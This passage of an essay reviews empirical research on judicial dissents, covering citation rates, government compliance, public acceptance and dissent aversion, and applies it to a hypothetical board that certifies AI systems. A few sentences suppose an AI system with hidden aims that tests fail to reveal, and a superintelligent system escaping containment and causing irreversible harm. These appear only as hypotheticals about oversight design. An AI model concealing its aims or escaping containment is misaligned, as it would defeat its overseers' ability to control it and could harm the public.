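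The averages don't show how many dissents were never cited. Of the 80 appeals dissents, 72 were never cited in their own region and 75 were never cited in another. Of the 206 Supreme Court dissents that stood alone, the Court itself never cited 175.

A much larger study, described in SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* (2018), found a similar figure for the Supreme Court. The political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson collected 5,795 dissents from 1937 to 2014. Later majority opinions had cited 923 of them, about 16 per cent, in a way that was not negative. This is a generous measure of success, because a majority can cite a dissent for a minor point without adopting its conclusion, as Jackson did with Stone's.

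Hinkle and Nelson also found that dissents with more negative emotional language and more unusual words had more influence on later law, while positive emotional words had no significant effect. Smelcer (2015), in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court*, found that better-crafted dissents were more likely to be cited and discussed. Both results could be true, but the first is a warning for any panel that wants readers to judge a dissent by its evidence, because a calm, technical objection may be easier to overlook than a colourful one.

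Dissents are adopted less often than they are cited. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that about 1 per cent of the cases in the Supreme Court's previous twenty terms overruled an earlier decision. On Epstein and colleagues' figures, about 62 of every 100 Supreme Court cases have a dissent. Blaustein and Field found that 90 overruling decisions undid 122 earlier ones, or about 1.4 each. If these rates held steady, and if every overruled decision had originally drawn a dissent, the Court would eventually overrule only about 2 per cent of its divided decisions. This rough estimate leaves out dissents that succeed through legislation or the gradual erosion of a precedent, but it suggests that dissents very rarely become law through an overruling.

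Other courts have also rarely turned dissents into majority law. *'The intelligence of a future day'*, a study of constitutional cases in the High Court of Australia between 1981 and 2003, found that the court very rarely reversed a precedent in favour of the original minority opinion. In international criminal cases, Combs found only three positions from separate opinions that a majority in a different case later adopted. In one of the three, a Cambodian war crimes court followed two dissenting judges from the Yugoslav tribunal in 2010, but its appeal chamber reversed the ruling less than two years later, in 2012.

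Dunoff and Pollack reached a more favourable conclusion about the two European courts and the ICJ. They found that dissents, their term for all separate opinions, help the law develop, but found little evidence that dissents form the basis of later majority rulings. These findings are consistent because a separate opinion can show lawyers what a judgment leaves unsettled, or give scholars an argument to work with, even if no majority ever accepts its conclusion.

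### Why most dissents are not reused

Many dissents concern questions that never come up again. Combs divided the legal issues in her sample into 83 categories and found that 45 appeared in only one or two separate opinions. Most of the legal disagreements were also about how to apply an agreed rule to the facts of one case. A later court has little use for such an argument unless it faces very similar facts.

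Dissents about the facts had even less influence. Later majorities cited only 8 of 60 purely factual dissents (13 per cent), compared with 34 of 94 legal ones (36 per cent). Factual questions, such as whether a witness saw a particular massacre, rarely matter beyond the defendant's own trial.

A certifying board's dissents would mostly be about facts, which seems discouraging, but some of the factual questions would recur. If one member argued that tests could not reveal an AI system's hidden aims, the same objection would probably apply to the next developer's system. An objection to a faulty component in one system would be more like a dispute over one witness's testimony, which is unlikely to matter in later cases.

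### Survivorship bias

People who estimate how often dissents become law from the examples they remember will guess far too high. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that are still visible. Law students read Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* because the Court eventually rejected segregation, but they seldom read the thousands of dissents from rulings that nobody now wants to change.

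Blaustein and Field counted votes on both sides of each change in the law, so their figures include some of the forgotten dissents. By their count, the Court had overruled itself 90 times up to its 1956 term. Brandeis's record looks prophetic because he had dissented in 22 of the decisions that the Court later overruled and in only two of the decisions that overruled them. Justice Felix Frankfurter had dissented in only three of the overruled decisions but in 13 of the overruling ones, where he wanted to keep the old law. Justice Pierce Butler had dissented in none of the overruled decisions and seven of the overruling ones.

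Frankfurter wrote the majority opinion in *Gobitis* and a long, heartfelt dissent in *Barnette*. He was as convinced as Stone, the dissenter in *Gobitis*, had been that his colleagues had made a serious mistake. A reader in 1943 could not have predicted which view would last from how strongly each man held his.

Of the 122 overruled decisions in the study, 77, or 63 per cent, had originally divided the Court. Blaustein and Field counted only overruled decisions, not the divided decisions that survived, so this percentage is not a dissent's chance of success.

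Selection may also remove the strongest dissents before publication. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a judge with a very damaging objection can often make the majority compromise or give way by threatening to dissent. If so, low citation rates are better evidence about published dissents than about the value of allowing judges to write them.

### Would the law have changed anyway?

Crediting a dissent with changing the law means believing that the law would have been different, or would have changed later, without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Harlan's dissent, but researchers can look at cases in which nobody dissented.

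Blaustein and Field counted 45 unanimous decisions among the 122 that were overruled, or 37 per cent. In these cases, judges corrected what they saw as errors without a dissent to guide them. More recently, in 2024, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), one of its most frequently cited decisions on the powers of federal agencies, although no Justice had dissented from it. In four of the older cases, the pressure to overrule came from outside the Court. A state's highest court interpreted the state's constitution or statute differently, and the Supreme Court changed its ruling to conform.

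However, divided decisions seem to have been more vulnerable to overruling than unanimous ones. A 63 per cent rate of division among the overruled decisions is strikingly high, because many of them date from a period when, on the figures Scalia cited, only about 15 per cent of cases had any separate opinion. Benjamin and Desmarais also found that later courts are less likely to overrule, criticise or question a precedent if its majority was larger or more ideologically diverse.

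But a dissent and a later overruling can have a common cause. A weak majority opinion may fail to convince two Justices in 1920 and five in 1940, and the five might have noticed the weakness even if the two had not dissented. The correlation therefore shows that dissents help identify precedents at risk, but not that they cause the risk.

Combs comes closest to a direct comparison. Appeal chambers reversed at least part of 51 of the 69 unanimous trial judgments that were appealed (74 per cent) and 26 of the 33 that had separate opinions (79 per cent). The gap should be larger if a trial judge's dissent usually revealed errors that the appeal judges would otherwise have missed. However, 33 judgments are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and the reversals include partial ones that may have had nothing to do with the dissent.

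In 10 of the 12 appeals that adopted a position from a trial dissent, the appeal judges did not mention the dissent when they analysed the issue. Combs is cautious about inferring that the dissent influenced the judges in such cases. For example, when appeal judges at two tribunals rejected a rule on aiding and abetting, they adopted the position of the dissenting judge Liu Daqun without citing him. Academics had also criticised the rule fiercely, and may have been just as persuasive.

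A court's failure to cite a dissent is weak evidence that the dissent had no influence, though. Lawyers had cited the trial dissents in at least ten of the twelve appeals, so the judges knew about them and may have used their arguments without citing them. Citations can also overstate a dissent's influence. Empirical SCOTUS found that the Justices' citations to earlier separate opinions cluster in particular cases, often those in which the Court overturns a precedent. A majority that has already decided to overrule a case has good reason to look for a respected predecessor who agreed.

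The seven famous dissents differ in how much they contributed to later changes in the law. The case for Denning's is strong, because it set out a worked-out legal rule that the higher court discussed and approved. Ginsburg's identified a defect that Congress could fix, and legislators repeated her explanation. White's gave the *Dobbs* majority a useful quotation, but decades of political campaigning and three appointments to the Court did more to change the result. Harlan's is the most famous, but its direct effect on *Brown* is among the hardest to demonstrate.

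### Winning is not the same as being right

A dissent becomes law when people with enough authority accept it. They may be mistaken, and later authorities may change the law again.

In American abortion law, for example, two incompatible dissents both prevailed. O'Connor proposed in her *Akron* dissent (1983) that courts ask whether a restriction places an "undue burden" on a woman seeking an abortion. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court used this test in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) in place of the stricter standard it had applied since *Roe*. Thirty years later, the *Dobbs* majority abolished both the test and the right it protected, and quoted White's dissent instead. Adoption therefore can't prove that a dissent was correct, because O'Connor's test would then have been right in 1992 and wrong in 2022 under the same constitutional text.

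People can also disagree about what a victorious dissent meant. When the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in 2023, both sides agreed that *Plessy* was wrong. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted Harlan's line about a color-blind constitution, but the dissenters thought this turned an argument against segregation into an argument against remedies for it.

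In one respect, a dissent about an AI system's safety would be easier to check than a legal dissent. If a member of the certifying board warned that the containment would fail, and it then failed, the failure would show that the warning was sound, even before a new majority agreed. Waiting for a new majority would also be a poor way to correct a mistaken certification. The decisions in Blaustein and Field's study stood for a median of 17 years before the Court overruled them, and an escaped superintelligent system could do irreversible harm in far less time.

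If the containment held, the result would be harder to interpret. Suppose the dissenter had put the chance of failure at 10 per cent and thought this too high. Even if that estimate was right, the containment would be expected to hold nine times out of ten. One success would be weak evidence against the estimate, and would not settle whether the board should have taken the risk.

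## Whether an open split weakens a ruling

Few dissents become law, and those that do usually take years, but any harm a dissent does to the ruling would begin as soon as the court publishes it. Judges have long worried about this, and *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) collects several of their warnings. Dissenting in *Pollock*, the 1895 income tax case, Justice Edward White wrote that all an elaborate dissent can do is "weaken the effect of the opinion of the majority". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Bush v. Gore* (2000), which settled a presidential election, feared that a split would undermine "the public's confidence in the Court itself".

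These warnings conflate two different harms. People might be slower to obey a divided court, or they might think less of it and its ruling. Researchers have studied obedience by checking what governments did after a judgment, and opinion mostly through surveys. The two kinds of research support different conclusions about whether a split weakens a ruling.

### What governments do after a split

In *The Dilemma of Dissent* (2020), the political scientists Daniel Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen studied whether states obey two courts that cannot enforce their own judgments. The courts were the European Court of Human Rights and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states in Latin America and the Caribbean.

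Their theory builds on Shapiro's account of how courts get losers to accept defeat. A government that dislikes a judgment tends to comply when it is under pressure at home, for example from campaigners, opposition politicians or officials who already wanted the change. These people gain influence by saying that the law is on their side. A dissent lets their opponents reply that some judges disagreed.

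Politicians and courts do use dissents in this way. In 2015 Italy's Constitutional Court held that Italian judges had to follow the Strasbourg court only where its case law was "consolidated", and it treated well-argued dissents as a sign that the case law was not. In Norway, opposition politicians resisted a law implementing a Strasbourg judgment against the country by stressing that the judges had been split by the smallest possible majority.

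The Inter-American Court has seven judges and often orders several remedies in one judgment, such as paying compensation, changing a law and prosecuting the people responsible. It later holds hearings to check on each order. Naurin and Stiansen examined 1,272 orders from 138 judgments against 21 states. They counted an order as obeyed only if the Court had declared full compliance, which it had done for 55 per cent of the orders. At least one judge had voted against 80 of the orders. This figure excludes dissents that called for a stronger remedy, because they give a government no excuse for doing less.

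A simple comparison of split and unanimous orders showed no significant difference in compliance. But most of the split orders were for payment, and states had fully complied with 71 per cent of payment orders, compared with 24 per cent of orders to change the law and 15 per cent of orders for prosecutions or other action by the courts. Once the researchers allowed for the type of remedy, dissent was associated with much lower compliance. With all their controls included, the average predicted probability of full compliance was 0.24 for a split order and 0.56 for a unanimous one.

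The Strasbourg data covered 3,735 judgments, each the first to identify a particular violation in a particular country. States had complied with 2,474 of them by June 2016. Because even a willing state can take many years to comply, the researchers measured how long compliance took. In 425 of the judgments, about 11 per cent, at least one judge had dissented in the government's favour.

| Judges dissenting in the government's favour | Estimated extra time to comply |
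|---|---|
| At least one judge | About 5 months |
| At least one judge from another country | About 6 months |
| Three of the seven judges | Nearly 8 months |
| Three of the six judges from other countries | About 11 months |

The median time to comply was about 51 months, so even the longest of these delays would add only about a fifth. That estimate is also for an evenly split panel, which is rare. On average, fewer than 3 per cent of the judges on a panel dissented in the government's favour, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

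### Controversy as a rival explanation

Some cases are controversial enough to produce both a dissent and a defiant government without either affecting the other. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica*, one judge dissented because he disagreed with the majority about whether life begins at conception. Many Costa Ricans shared his objection and would probably have resisted a unanimous ruling too.

Naurin and Stiansen tried to control for this by measuring how hard each state had fought before the judgment. They counted its procedural objections and recorded whether it had admitted responsibility and whether it had appointed its own judge for the case. Dissents were concentrated in the hard-fought cases, and there were none where the state had admitted responsibility. But adding these controls barely changed the estimated effect of dissent.

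The Inter-American result is still fragile. By the study's own calculation, it would lose statistical significance if the analysis had missed a factor that correlated at just 0.15 with both dissent and compliance. The 80 split orders also came from only 11 judgments against six states, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference. In most of these cases the losing government had appointed the dissenting judge, who may be repeating objections that the government would have acted on anyway.

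The Strasbourg figures are less open to that last criticism, because the association became slightly stronger when the researchers left out the judge from the country concerned. The comparison could also understate the harm that dissent does. If judges suppress their disagreements when they expect defiance, as the Supreme Court did in *Brown*, some of the unanimous judgments will be among the hardest to enforce.

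The Strasbourg court chooses most of the judges on a panel by rotation or lottery, so some panels will by chance include more judges who tend to dissent. Checking whether governments comply more slowly with those panels' judgments should be a better test. Naurin and Stiansen tried this, but the make-up of a panel predicted dissent too weakly to give a reliable answer. They do not claim to have proved that dissent causes delay, and they doubt that human rights courts should suppress dissent.

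The study compares judgments with and without dissents. But a court deciding whether to allow dissents also needs to know whether a public split does more harm than an equally deep one kept from outsiders, because a ban would hide the judges' disagreement without resolving it.

### What people say in surveys

Survey experiments can make this comparison because researchers randomly vary what each person hears about the vote. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) reviews the American work. A 1987 study of opinion polls before and after 18 Supreme Court decisions found that unanimity made no significant difference, but only two of the decisions were unanimous. In 2005, researchers asked people about an imaginary ruling on the Florida ballots from the 2000 presidential election. Some heard that nearly all the judges had agreed, others that they had divided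 along party lines. The difference had little effect on whether people accepted the outcome, perhaps because so many had already made up their minds about the election.

In *Courting the Public*, Zink, Spriggs and Scott (2009) found that unanimity increased support for Supreme Court rulings on abortion, school prayer and bankruptcy alike. They gave people invented newspaper articles that varied at random in whether the Court was unanimous or narrowly divided, whether it followed or overruled precedent, and which side won.

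Later researchers disagree about whose support unanimity increased. Bentsen says that it won over even people who disliked the result. But in *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent*, the dissertation behind his later article, Salamone (2011) says that it only strengthened the agreement of people who already favoured the result. The difference matters because a court mostly needs more support from people who wanted the opposite ruling.

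Salamone also criticises the experiment's design. All the participants were political science students at one Californian university. They learned about the vote and the treatment of precedent together, so their reaction to one may have depended on the other. The experiment also could not distinguish the effect of a lone dissent from that of a 5–4 split.

In his own experiments, he divided a nationally representative sample into four groups. Three were told that the Court had ruled unanimously, 8–1 or 5–4, respectively, and the fourth was told nothing about the vote. The rulings concerned same-sex unions, an employer's access to workers' messages, and contract disputes. The vote made no difference on same-sex unions, the issue people felt most strongly about. On contract disputes, which few people care about, a large majority on the Court made people who disagreed with the ruling more willing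 to accept it.

In the privacy case, people who disliked the ruling accepted it more readily if the Court had divided, whether by 8–1 or 5–4, which is the reverse of what Shapiro's theory predicts. Salamone's explanation is procedural justice, the idea that people accept an unwelcome decision more easily if they think the process was fair. A dissent shows the losing side that someone on the bench agreed with them. The effect seems to be limited to the Supreme Court, because Salamone found nothing similar when the ruling came from a lower court.

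Bentsen ran a similar experiment in Norway. The country's Supreme Court began publishing individual opinions in 1863, after resisting the idea for over four decades, partly out of concern for its reputation. About one in five of its decisions now has a dissent. In late 2016, Bentsen had 1,085 people read about three fictitious rulings on the children of deported immigrants, workers' messages and disputes between neighbours. One group was told that the court was unanimous, another that it had divided 3–2, and a third was told nothing about the vote.

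That third group is in much the same position as the public in a country whose court keeps its votes secret. Acceptance of the asylum ruling was 9 per cent higher among people who heard about the 3–2 split than in this group, whether or not they liked the ruling. Acceptance of the other two rulings was about 4 per cent higher, too little to rule out chance. A split did not reduce acceptance on any of the three issues.

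Bentsen's figures do not show that a split is better than unanimity, though. Acceptance of the asylum ruling was also 5 per cent higher among people who heard that it was unanimous, and the difference between that and the 9 per cent for a split is well within the margin of error. Only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant. Whether people liked the result affected acceptance far more than the vote did. Among people who heard nothing about the vote, acceptance was 53 to 68 per cent lower for those who had opposed the outcome from the start.

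The American results may also be out of date. According to Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, Republicans and Democrats now see the Supreme Court very differently, which was much less true when Zink and Salamone did their research. Wedeking and Zilis (2026), in *Supreme Court Legitimacy in a New Media Era*, asked people to read an article about an election law ruling. Describing the ruling in ideological terms affected how legitimate readers considered the Court, depending on their party, but a negative tone had no effect. *No Shelter in Unanimity: The Limits of Consensus for Supreme Court Legitimacy* (2026) studies the vote itself in three experiments based on real rulings.

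### What newspapers do with a split

Participants in an experiment hear about the vote from a researcher, but the public usually hears about it from journalists, who favor conflict. Salamone's dissertation examined editorials about divided Supreme Court decisions from the 1994 to 2004 terms. Other things being equal, the expected number of editorials was 2.15 for a 5–4 decision and 1.22 for an 8–1 decision. Hostile editorials accounted for almost all of the difference. An 8–1 decision drew about a fifth as many of them as a 5–4 decision, while the number of friendly editorials hardly changed.

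Salamone's example is *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the Court allowed a city to take people's homes for private development. Most lawyers had expected the city to win, and the national press had shown little interest. After the 5–4 ruling, 15 of 23 newspapers in one index published editorials about it, 13 of them critical. This case alone is weak evidence, since a family losing its home could have drawn coverage whatever the vote. But the wider pattern held after he allowed for the type of case and other signs of its importance.

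A split could therefore harm a court through press coverage even if the vote count alone bothers nobody. The experiments that give people only the vote count would miss this effect. Most of them also leave out the dissent, so they cannot show how people react to a judge's angry explanation of why the majority is wrong.

### When the split looks like bias

Dunoff and Pollack compared the ICJ and the two European courts and found that the presence of dissents has little systematic effect on a court's legitimacy, meaning people's belief that the court has a right to rule. They tested this on controversial cases, where any harm from dissent should have been easiest to find. In their view, the damage comes from patterns of dissent that make the judges look biased.

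One was the ICJ's *South West Africa* judgment of 1966. South Africa governed the territory, now Namibia, under an old League of Nations mandate and had extended apartheid there. Ethiopia and Liberia brought the case in 1960. Falk (1967) explains in *The South West Africa Cases* that people expected the case to show newly independent states that international courts could advance their goals as well as obstruct them. In 1962 the Court decided by 8 votes to 7 that the case could go ahead.

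*Justice and the International Court* describes how, by 1966, one judge had died, another was ill and a third had stood aside. The remaining fourteen divided seven to seven. The President, Sir Percy Spender of Australia, used his casting vote, and the Court held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right to bring the claim after all. It never ruled on segregation. Spender and the British judge, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, had made much the same argument in a joint dissent in 1962, so a change in membership turned a dissent into law within four years.

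The vote looked bad mostly for reasons other than its closeness. The judges who sided with South Africa came from South Africa itself, Australia and five European countries. Five of the seven on the other side came from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The judge who stood aside was Sir Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan. *Justice and the International Court* presumes that he did so because Ethiopia and Liberia had once picked him as their own judge for the case. But *Decolonizing the International Court of Justice* (Kattan, 2014) re-examines the matter using government archives and an unpublished manuscript by Spender. It finds that the manuscript raises "uncomfortable questions" about politics inside the Court.

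Critics targeted the judges. *The World Court*, a newspaper report from that July, predicted that the losers would blame the Court's changed composition. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Legal Victory for Racism*, African states at the United Nations swore to block the re-election of any judge who had voted against Ethiopia and Liberia. The judicial trilemma describes this threat.

The case supports Dunoff and Pollack's diagnosis, but it does not rule out that publishing the votes also did harm. A voting pattern can suggest bias only if outsiders know how each judge voted. Had the Court kept the names secret, its critics would have had less evidence, though they would still have known who was on the bench and might have suspected something worse. The dissents may also have helped the Court by showing the new states that half of its judges would have heard their case.

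Dunoff and Pollack studied the response to *Hirst* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights' 12–5 ruling against Britain's ban on voting by prisoners. They searched for press coverage from the day of the judgment to the end of that month and found 28 articles, 25 of them in British publications. There were 23 news reports, four editorials against the ruling and one in favour. They recorded whether each article mentioned the split or the dissents, and whether anyone used them to attack the ruling or the Court. They did the same with 39 items on a 2014 judgment that upheld France's ban on face veils over two dissents. They also checked what legal scholars wrote about *Hirst*. Two of the later articles they cite never mention the dissents, and a third gives the vote once without discussing the dissents.

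But Lord Scott, a senior judge, did use the *Hirst* dissents against the ruling. Naurin and Stiansen quote him telling the House of Lords, during a debate on compliance, that he found them "far more convincing" than the majority's opinion. A search of newspapers from the first few weeks would have missed his speech. If dissents weaken rulings in parliaments and ministries while officials are working out how to respond, early press coverage is the wrong place to look for that effect.

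Combs (2024) warns against applying one answer to every court. In an article on trials for mass atrocities, she concludes that separate opinions probably damage the legitimacy of international criminal courts, because those courts are already fragile. This fits Scalia's and Azizi's belief that a new court can withstand less open disagreement than an established one.

### Where the findings really conflict

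Naurin and Stiansen measured what governments did, and Dunoff and Pollack measured what people thought of the courts, so their results are compatible. A government can be slow to comply with a judgment even when it and its voters still respect the court.

Researchers disagree about why governments comply less after a dissent. Naurin and Stiansen think the judgment loses some of its legal authority in people's eyes. Dunoff and Pollack found little sign of such a loss, as did Bentsen. If they are right, controversy may explain most of the link between dissent and defiance. Or the judgment may lose authority only among the few hundred officials, politicians and lawyers who deal with it, a loss that national surveys would not detect.

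Survey results differ on how a split affects people who dislike the ruling. Salamone and Bentsen both found cases in which a split made these people more accepting, whereas Zink and colleagues found that unanimity increased acceptance at least among people who already agreed with the ruling. Different samples, issues and questions could explain this. American researchers usually ask whether a ruling should be final or whether people should try to change it. Bentsen asked only whether it was acceptable, because Norwegians might not imagine that anyone could challenge their Supreme Court.

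A randomized experiment could settle much of this. Germany's constitutional court may choose whether to disclose its vote. A court with that power could draw lots to decide whether to announce the split in each case where the judges divided and none wished to write a dissent. Researchers could then compare how quickly officials complied with the two groups of rulings, and what officials and the public thought of them. The judges would have disagreed in both groups, so any difference would come from disclosing the split. A court might well refuse to take part, though. The study would also test only vote counts, so written dissents would need a separate experiment in which officials read a judgment with or without its dissent.

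### Orders and permissions

The human rights judgments that Naurin and Stiansen studied order a government to do something it would often rather not do, such as pay a victim or rewrite a law. If confidence in the judgment falls, the court loses authority and the government finds it easier to do nothing.

A certification would let a developer do what it had asked to do, so the developer would presumably go ahead whether the vote was 9–0 or 5–4. Doubts about the ruling might still lead others, such as legislators, insurers, investors or foreign governments, to try to stop the project or refuse to support it, which would make the permitted action less likely. That would be a loss only if the system is in fact safe, whereas failing to carry out a sound human rights judgment is a loss in any case.

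*South West Africa* is closer to a permission than the human rights cases are, because the 1966 judgment ordered nobody to do anything and left South Africa free to carry on as before. The UN General Assembly reacted about three months later, on 27 October 1966, by resolving to end South Africa's right to administer the territory, as Dugard recounts in *The Revocation of the Mandate for South West Africa*. The tied vote was only one of many reasons for this, but the episode shows how a ruling that leaves a powerful party free to act can lead others to intervene.

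But some of a certifying board's decisions would be orders. The board might refuse permission, or grant it on condition that the developer run further tests or shut the system down if certain warning signs appeared. A developer that resented such an order would be in the same position as a government that had lost in Strasbourg. A dissent arguing that the system was already safe enough would give the developer an excuse to delay complying or to ignore the order.

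## Whether the right to dissent improves the decision

A right to dissent might be worth some loss of compliance if it led courts to decide better. Ginsburg and Scalia thought it did, because a majority takes more care when it expects a public reply. Azizi feared the opposite, because a judge who can dissent has less reason to keep arguing with colleagues. All three relied mostly on their own experience as judges. Researchers have looked for the effect in changed votes, interviews and the text of opinions.

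### What a dissent costs and what it gains

Epstein and colleagues assume that judges, like other people, prefer to avoid unnecessary work. Judges have to write their fair share of majority opinions, but dissents are optional. A judge who disagrees will therefore dissent only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They call the reluctance that sometimes keeps a judge silent "dissent aversion".

Writing a dissent takes effort, which is a greater burden on a busy court. A Supreme Court Justice writes only eight to ten majority opinions a year, while a federal appeals judge wrote 54 on average in 2008. Dissenting can also lose a judge the goodwill of colleagues. The author of the majority opinion has to revise the draft to answer the criticism and may still look bad in public. Colleagues who resent this may be less willing to join the dissenter's own opinions later.

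Judges who dissent may gain influence, reputation and the satisfaction of speaking their minds. Later courts seldom cite dissents, so Epstein and colleagues think the gain in influence is usually small. But they accept that some judges enjoy dissenting enough to do it often.

A judge who might dissent has some leverage because a dissent creates extra work and ill will for the majority. Suppose two of three judges are mildly inclined to reject an appeal, and the third feels strongly that it should succeed. The third judge's threat to dissent is credible because that judge thinks expressing the view is worth the effort. If one colleague cares more about avoiding the work and ill will than about the result, that colleague will change sides. The remaining judge would then have to dissent alone, and may give way too. Epstein and colleagues think this helps explain why American appeals panels with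 appointees of both parties decide politically controversial cases differently from one-party panels.

The threat of a dissent can change a ruling without improving it, because in this model judges yield to the colleague who cares most, who may not have the best argument. A dissenter with a good argument does have leverage when she can show that the majority distorted the facts or the law, since publishing that would embarrass the majority. On the certifying board, a member who had found a failed test that the majority ignored would have this leverage, but a member who was merely stubborn would also have some.

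Supreme Court Justices often change their votes before a ruling comes out. Epstein and colleagues cite a study by Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, who found that at least one Justice did so in 36.6 per cent of cases between the 1969 and 1985 terms. Most of these Justices joined the majority. Justice Byron White, for example, moved to the majority in 22.5 per cent of the cases in which he had first voted with the minority, and moved the other way in only 3.3 per cent. We can't tell from these figures whether he was persuaded or just gave up, but they suggest that potential dissenters give in more often than they win anyone over.

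### Longer opinions and better ones

If dissents make majorities work harder, one sign should be longer majority opinions. Epstein and colleagues put the increase at about 20 per cent in the federal appeals courts, although the averages they report imply an increase of 41 per cent, from 3,354 words without a dissent to 4,733 with one. In the Supreme Court, majority opinions were 19 per cent longer when there was one dissenting opinion.

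Some of the extra words in majority opinions seem to be replies to the dissent. Among Supreme Court cases with oral argument and a signed opinion, a single dissent was associated with a majority opinion about 1,000 words longer if that opinion mentioned the dissent. If it didn't, the difference was 277 words, which could easily be due to chance. This fits Scalia's view that dissents force the majority to respond.

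Length is weak evidence of quality, though. Some judges write longer opinions than others, and much of an opinion may just recount the facts and history of the case. Hard cases also tend to produce both long opinions and dissents. Epstein and colleagues treat the additional words as a rough measure of the burden on the majority, and do not claim that they improve the opinion.

In *Diversity, Deliberation, and Judicial Opinion Writing*, Haire, Moyer and Treier (2013) measured how many points of law an opinion covers by counting its headnotes, the summaries of each point written by lawyers at West, a legal publisher. In about 2,000 published appeals decisions from 1997 to 2002, the median majority opinion covered ten points if a judge dissented and eight if the panel was unanimous. With other features of the case held constant, majority opinions covered about 28 per cent more points when there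 was a dissent. Concurring opinions made no significant difference, so only disagreement about the result seems to matter.

This does not show that dissent improves reasoning, though it is often what people have in mind when they say so. The study was about whether panels with more women and minority judges deliberate more thoroughly, and it included dissent only as a control. Haire and colleagues expressly decline to call opinions with more points of law "better", and note that an opinion with fewer may give lower courts clearer guidance.

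There is also evidence that majority and dissenting opinions do not engage closely with each other. In *Judicial disharmony*, Niblett and Yoon (2015) examined every published federal appeals decision with a dissent from 2001 to 2005. The majority and the dissent relied on largely different precedents. Precedents cited by only one side tended to match the ideology of the opinion's author, while those cited by both did not. A majority can answer an argument without citing the same cases, but this pattern suggests limited engagement. An expert board would have the same problem if its majority discussed the tests a system had passed and its dissenters discussed the ones it had failed.

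All these comparisons come from courts where every judge is free to dissent, so they cannot show what would happen if a court took that freedom away. They may also understate the benefit of the right to dissent, because an opinion that improved under the threat of a dissent counts as unanimous if nobody dissents.

Judges' private papers provide more direct evidence. Haire and colleagues describe research by Ryan Owens and Ryan Black, who used the files of a retired appeals judge in Washington. Owens and Black found many cases in which a judge circulated a draft opinion and then revised it in response to colleagues' suggestions or threats. It is hard to say how many of these revisions depended on the right to publish a dissent, since judges in Luxembourg and Rome also revise drafts for colleagues who have no such right.

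### What silence means

At least one Justice dissented in 62 per cent of Supreme Court cases between 1952 and 2008. In the federal appeals courts, the figure was 2.6 per cent of all cases decided on the merits, or about 8 per cent of those with a published opinion. The appeals judges may have agreed far more often, or they may have kept their disagreements to themselves.

Part of the gap is due to the number of judges. Epstein and colleagues suppose that each of *n* judges independently has a probability *p* of voting for one side, and that *d* is a judge's willingness to dissent when in the minority. The probability of at least one published dissent is then *d* × [1 − *pⁿ* − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*], where the bracketed term is the probability that the judges split.

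| Chance that each judge favours the same side | Willingness to dissent | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Always | 27% | 61% |
| 90% | One time in four | 7% | 15% |
| 70% | Always | 63% | 96% |
| 70% | One time in four | 16% | 24% |

The Supreme Court's dissent rate is more than seven times that of published appeals court decisions. Increasing the number of judges from three to nine only roughly doubles the rate, so Epstein and colleagues conclude that appeals judges are much more averse to dissent than Supreme Court justices.

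However, their formula can produce both rates even if judges have no aversion to dissent. Nine judges who are each 90 per cent likely to favour the same side would publish a dissent in 61 per cent of cases. Three judges who are each 97 per cent likely to favour the same side would publish one in about 9 per cent. Appeals judges might well agree that often, because they have to hear many routine appeals, whereas the Supreme Court selects difficult cases.

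Changes in workload are better evidence that judges hold back dissents. Across the federal appeals courts, a 10 per cent increase in cases per judge went with a fall of about 7 per cent in the dissent rate, and there is no obvious reason why busier judges should agree more. Further analysis of the Fifth Circuit, a large appeals court in the South, also pointed to a rising caseload, not the smaller number of judges, as the reason its dissent rate fell from 3.6 to 1.7 per cent after it was divided. The fall had at first seemed to show that judges also hold back to protect relationships, since judges on smaller courts may sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms.

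Publishing the vote count would not solve the problem, because dissent aversion also affects votes. Epstein and colleagues imagine a court with ten Republican appointees and two Democratic ones, who sit in random panels of three. If the Democratic appointees voted according to their own views, they would favour the conservative side in 30 per cent of cases. If they never dissented, they would vote for it in 63 per cent, because Republican appointees would usually outnumber them. Similarly, a lone sceptic on a board whose other members favour approval might leave a record of approvals despite having doubts.

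Outsiders also could not learn much from a certifying board's dissent rate. If each of nine members were 90 per cent likely to approve a system, but the board published only a quarter of its disagreements, the formula predicts a dissent in 15 per cent of rulings. The rate would be almost the same for a board whose members were each 98 per cent likely to approve and which published every disagreement.

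### Haters, fans and strategists

The Czech Constitutional Court keeps its votes secret but lets judges attach signed opinions, so an outvoted judge can choose to say nothing. For *I Have Spoken and Saved My Soul* (2026), Vartazaryan and Paulík interviewed nine of the fifteen judges in the summer of 2023 about how they make that choice. The judges spoke on condition of anonymity.

The judges fall into three groups by their attitude to the idea that a court should appear united. "Haters" of dissent think that once a majority has decided, nobody should comment further. "Fans" see disagreement as healthy, and one said that explaining a vote against the majority was an ethical duty. "Strategists" dissent when they think it will do some good, such as changing later case law or legislation. These are differences of degree, since every judge had dissented at some point. Between 2013 and 2023, the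 most frequent dissenter dissented in 73 of 9,185 decisions and the least frequent in 6 of 8,530.

Four motives came up in the interviews:

- **Previous experience.** Former judges of the lower courts were used to obeying higher courts, while academics were used to publishing their own views.
- **Emotion.** Some judges admitted that they sometimes wrote out of frustration, and one called dissent a "safety valve" that allowed the judges to keep working together.
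- **Workload.** Haters said they had no time to write dissents, fans wrote them anyway, and strategists weighed each one against their other cases.
- **Importance of the case.** Judges were more willing to dissent in cases they considered important, but they disagreed about which cases those were.

Epstein and colleagues' account of influence and reputation leaves out the emotional motive for dissent. Dissenting for this reason may do the court some good even if the dissent doesn't affect the law. In related research on the ordinary Czech courts, which do not allow dissents, one judge admitted to breaking pencils under the bench when outvoted.

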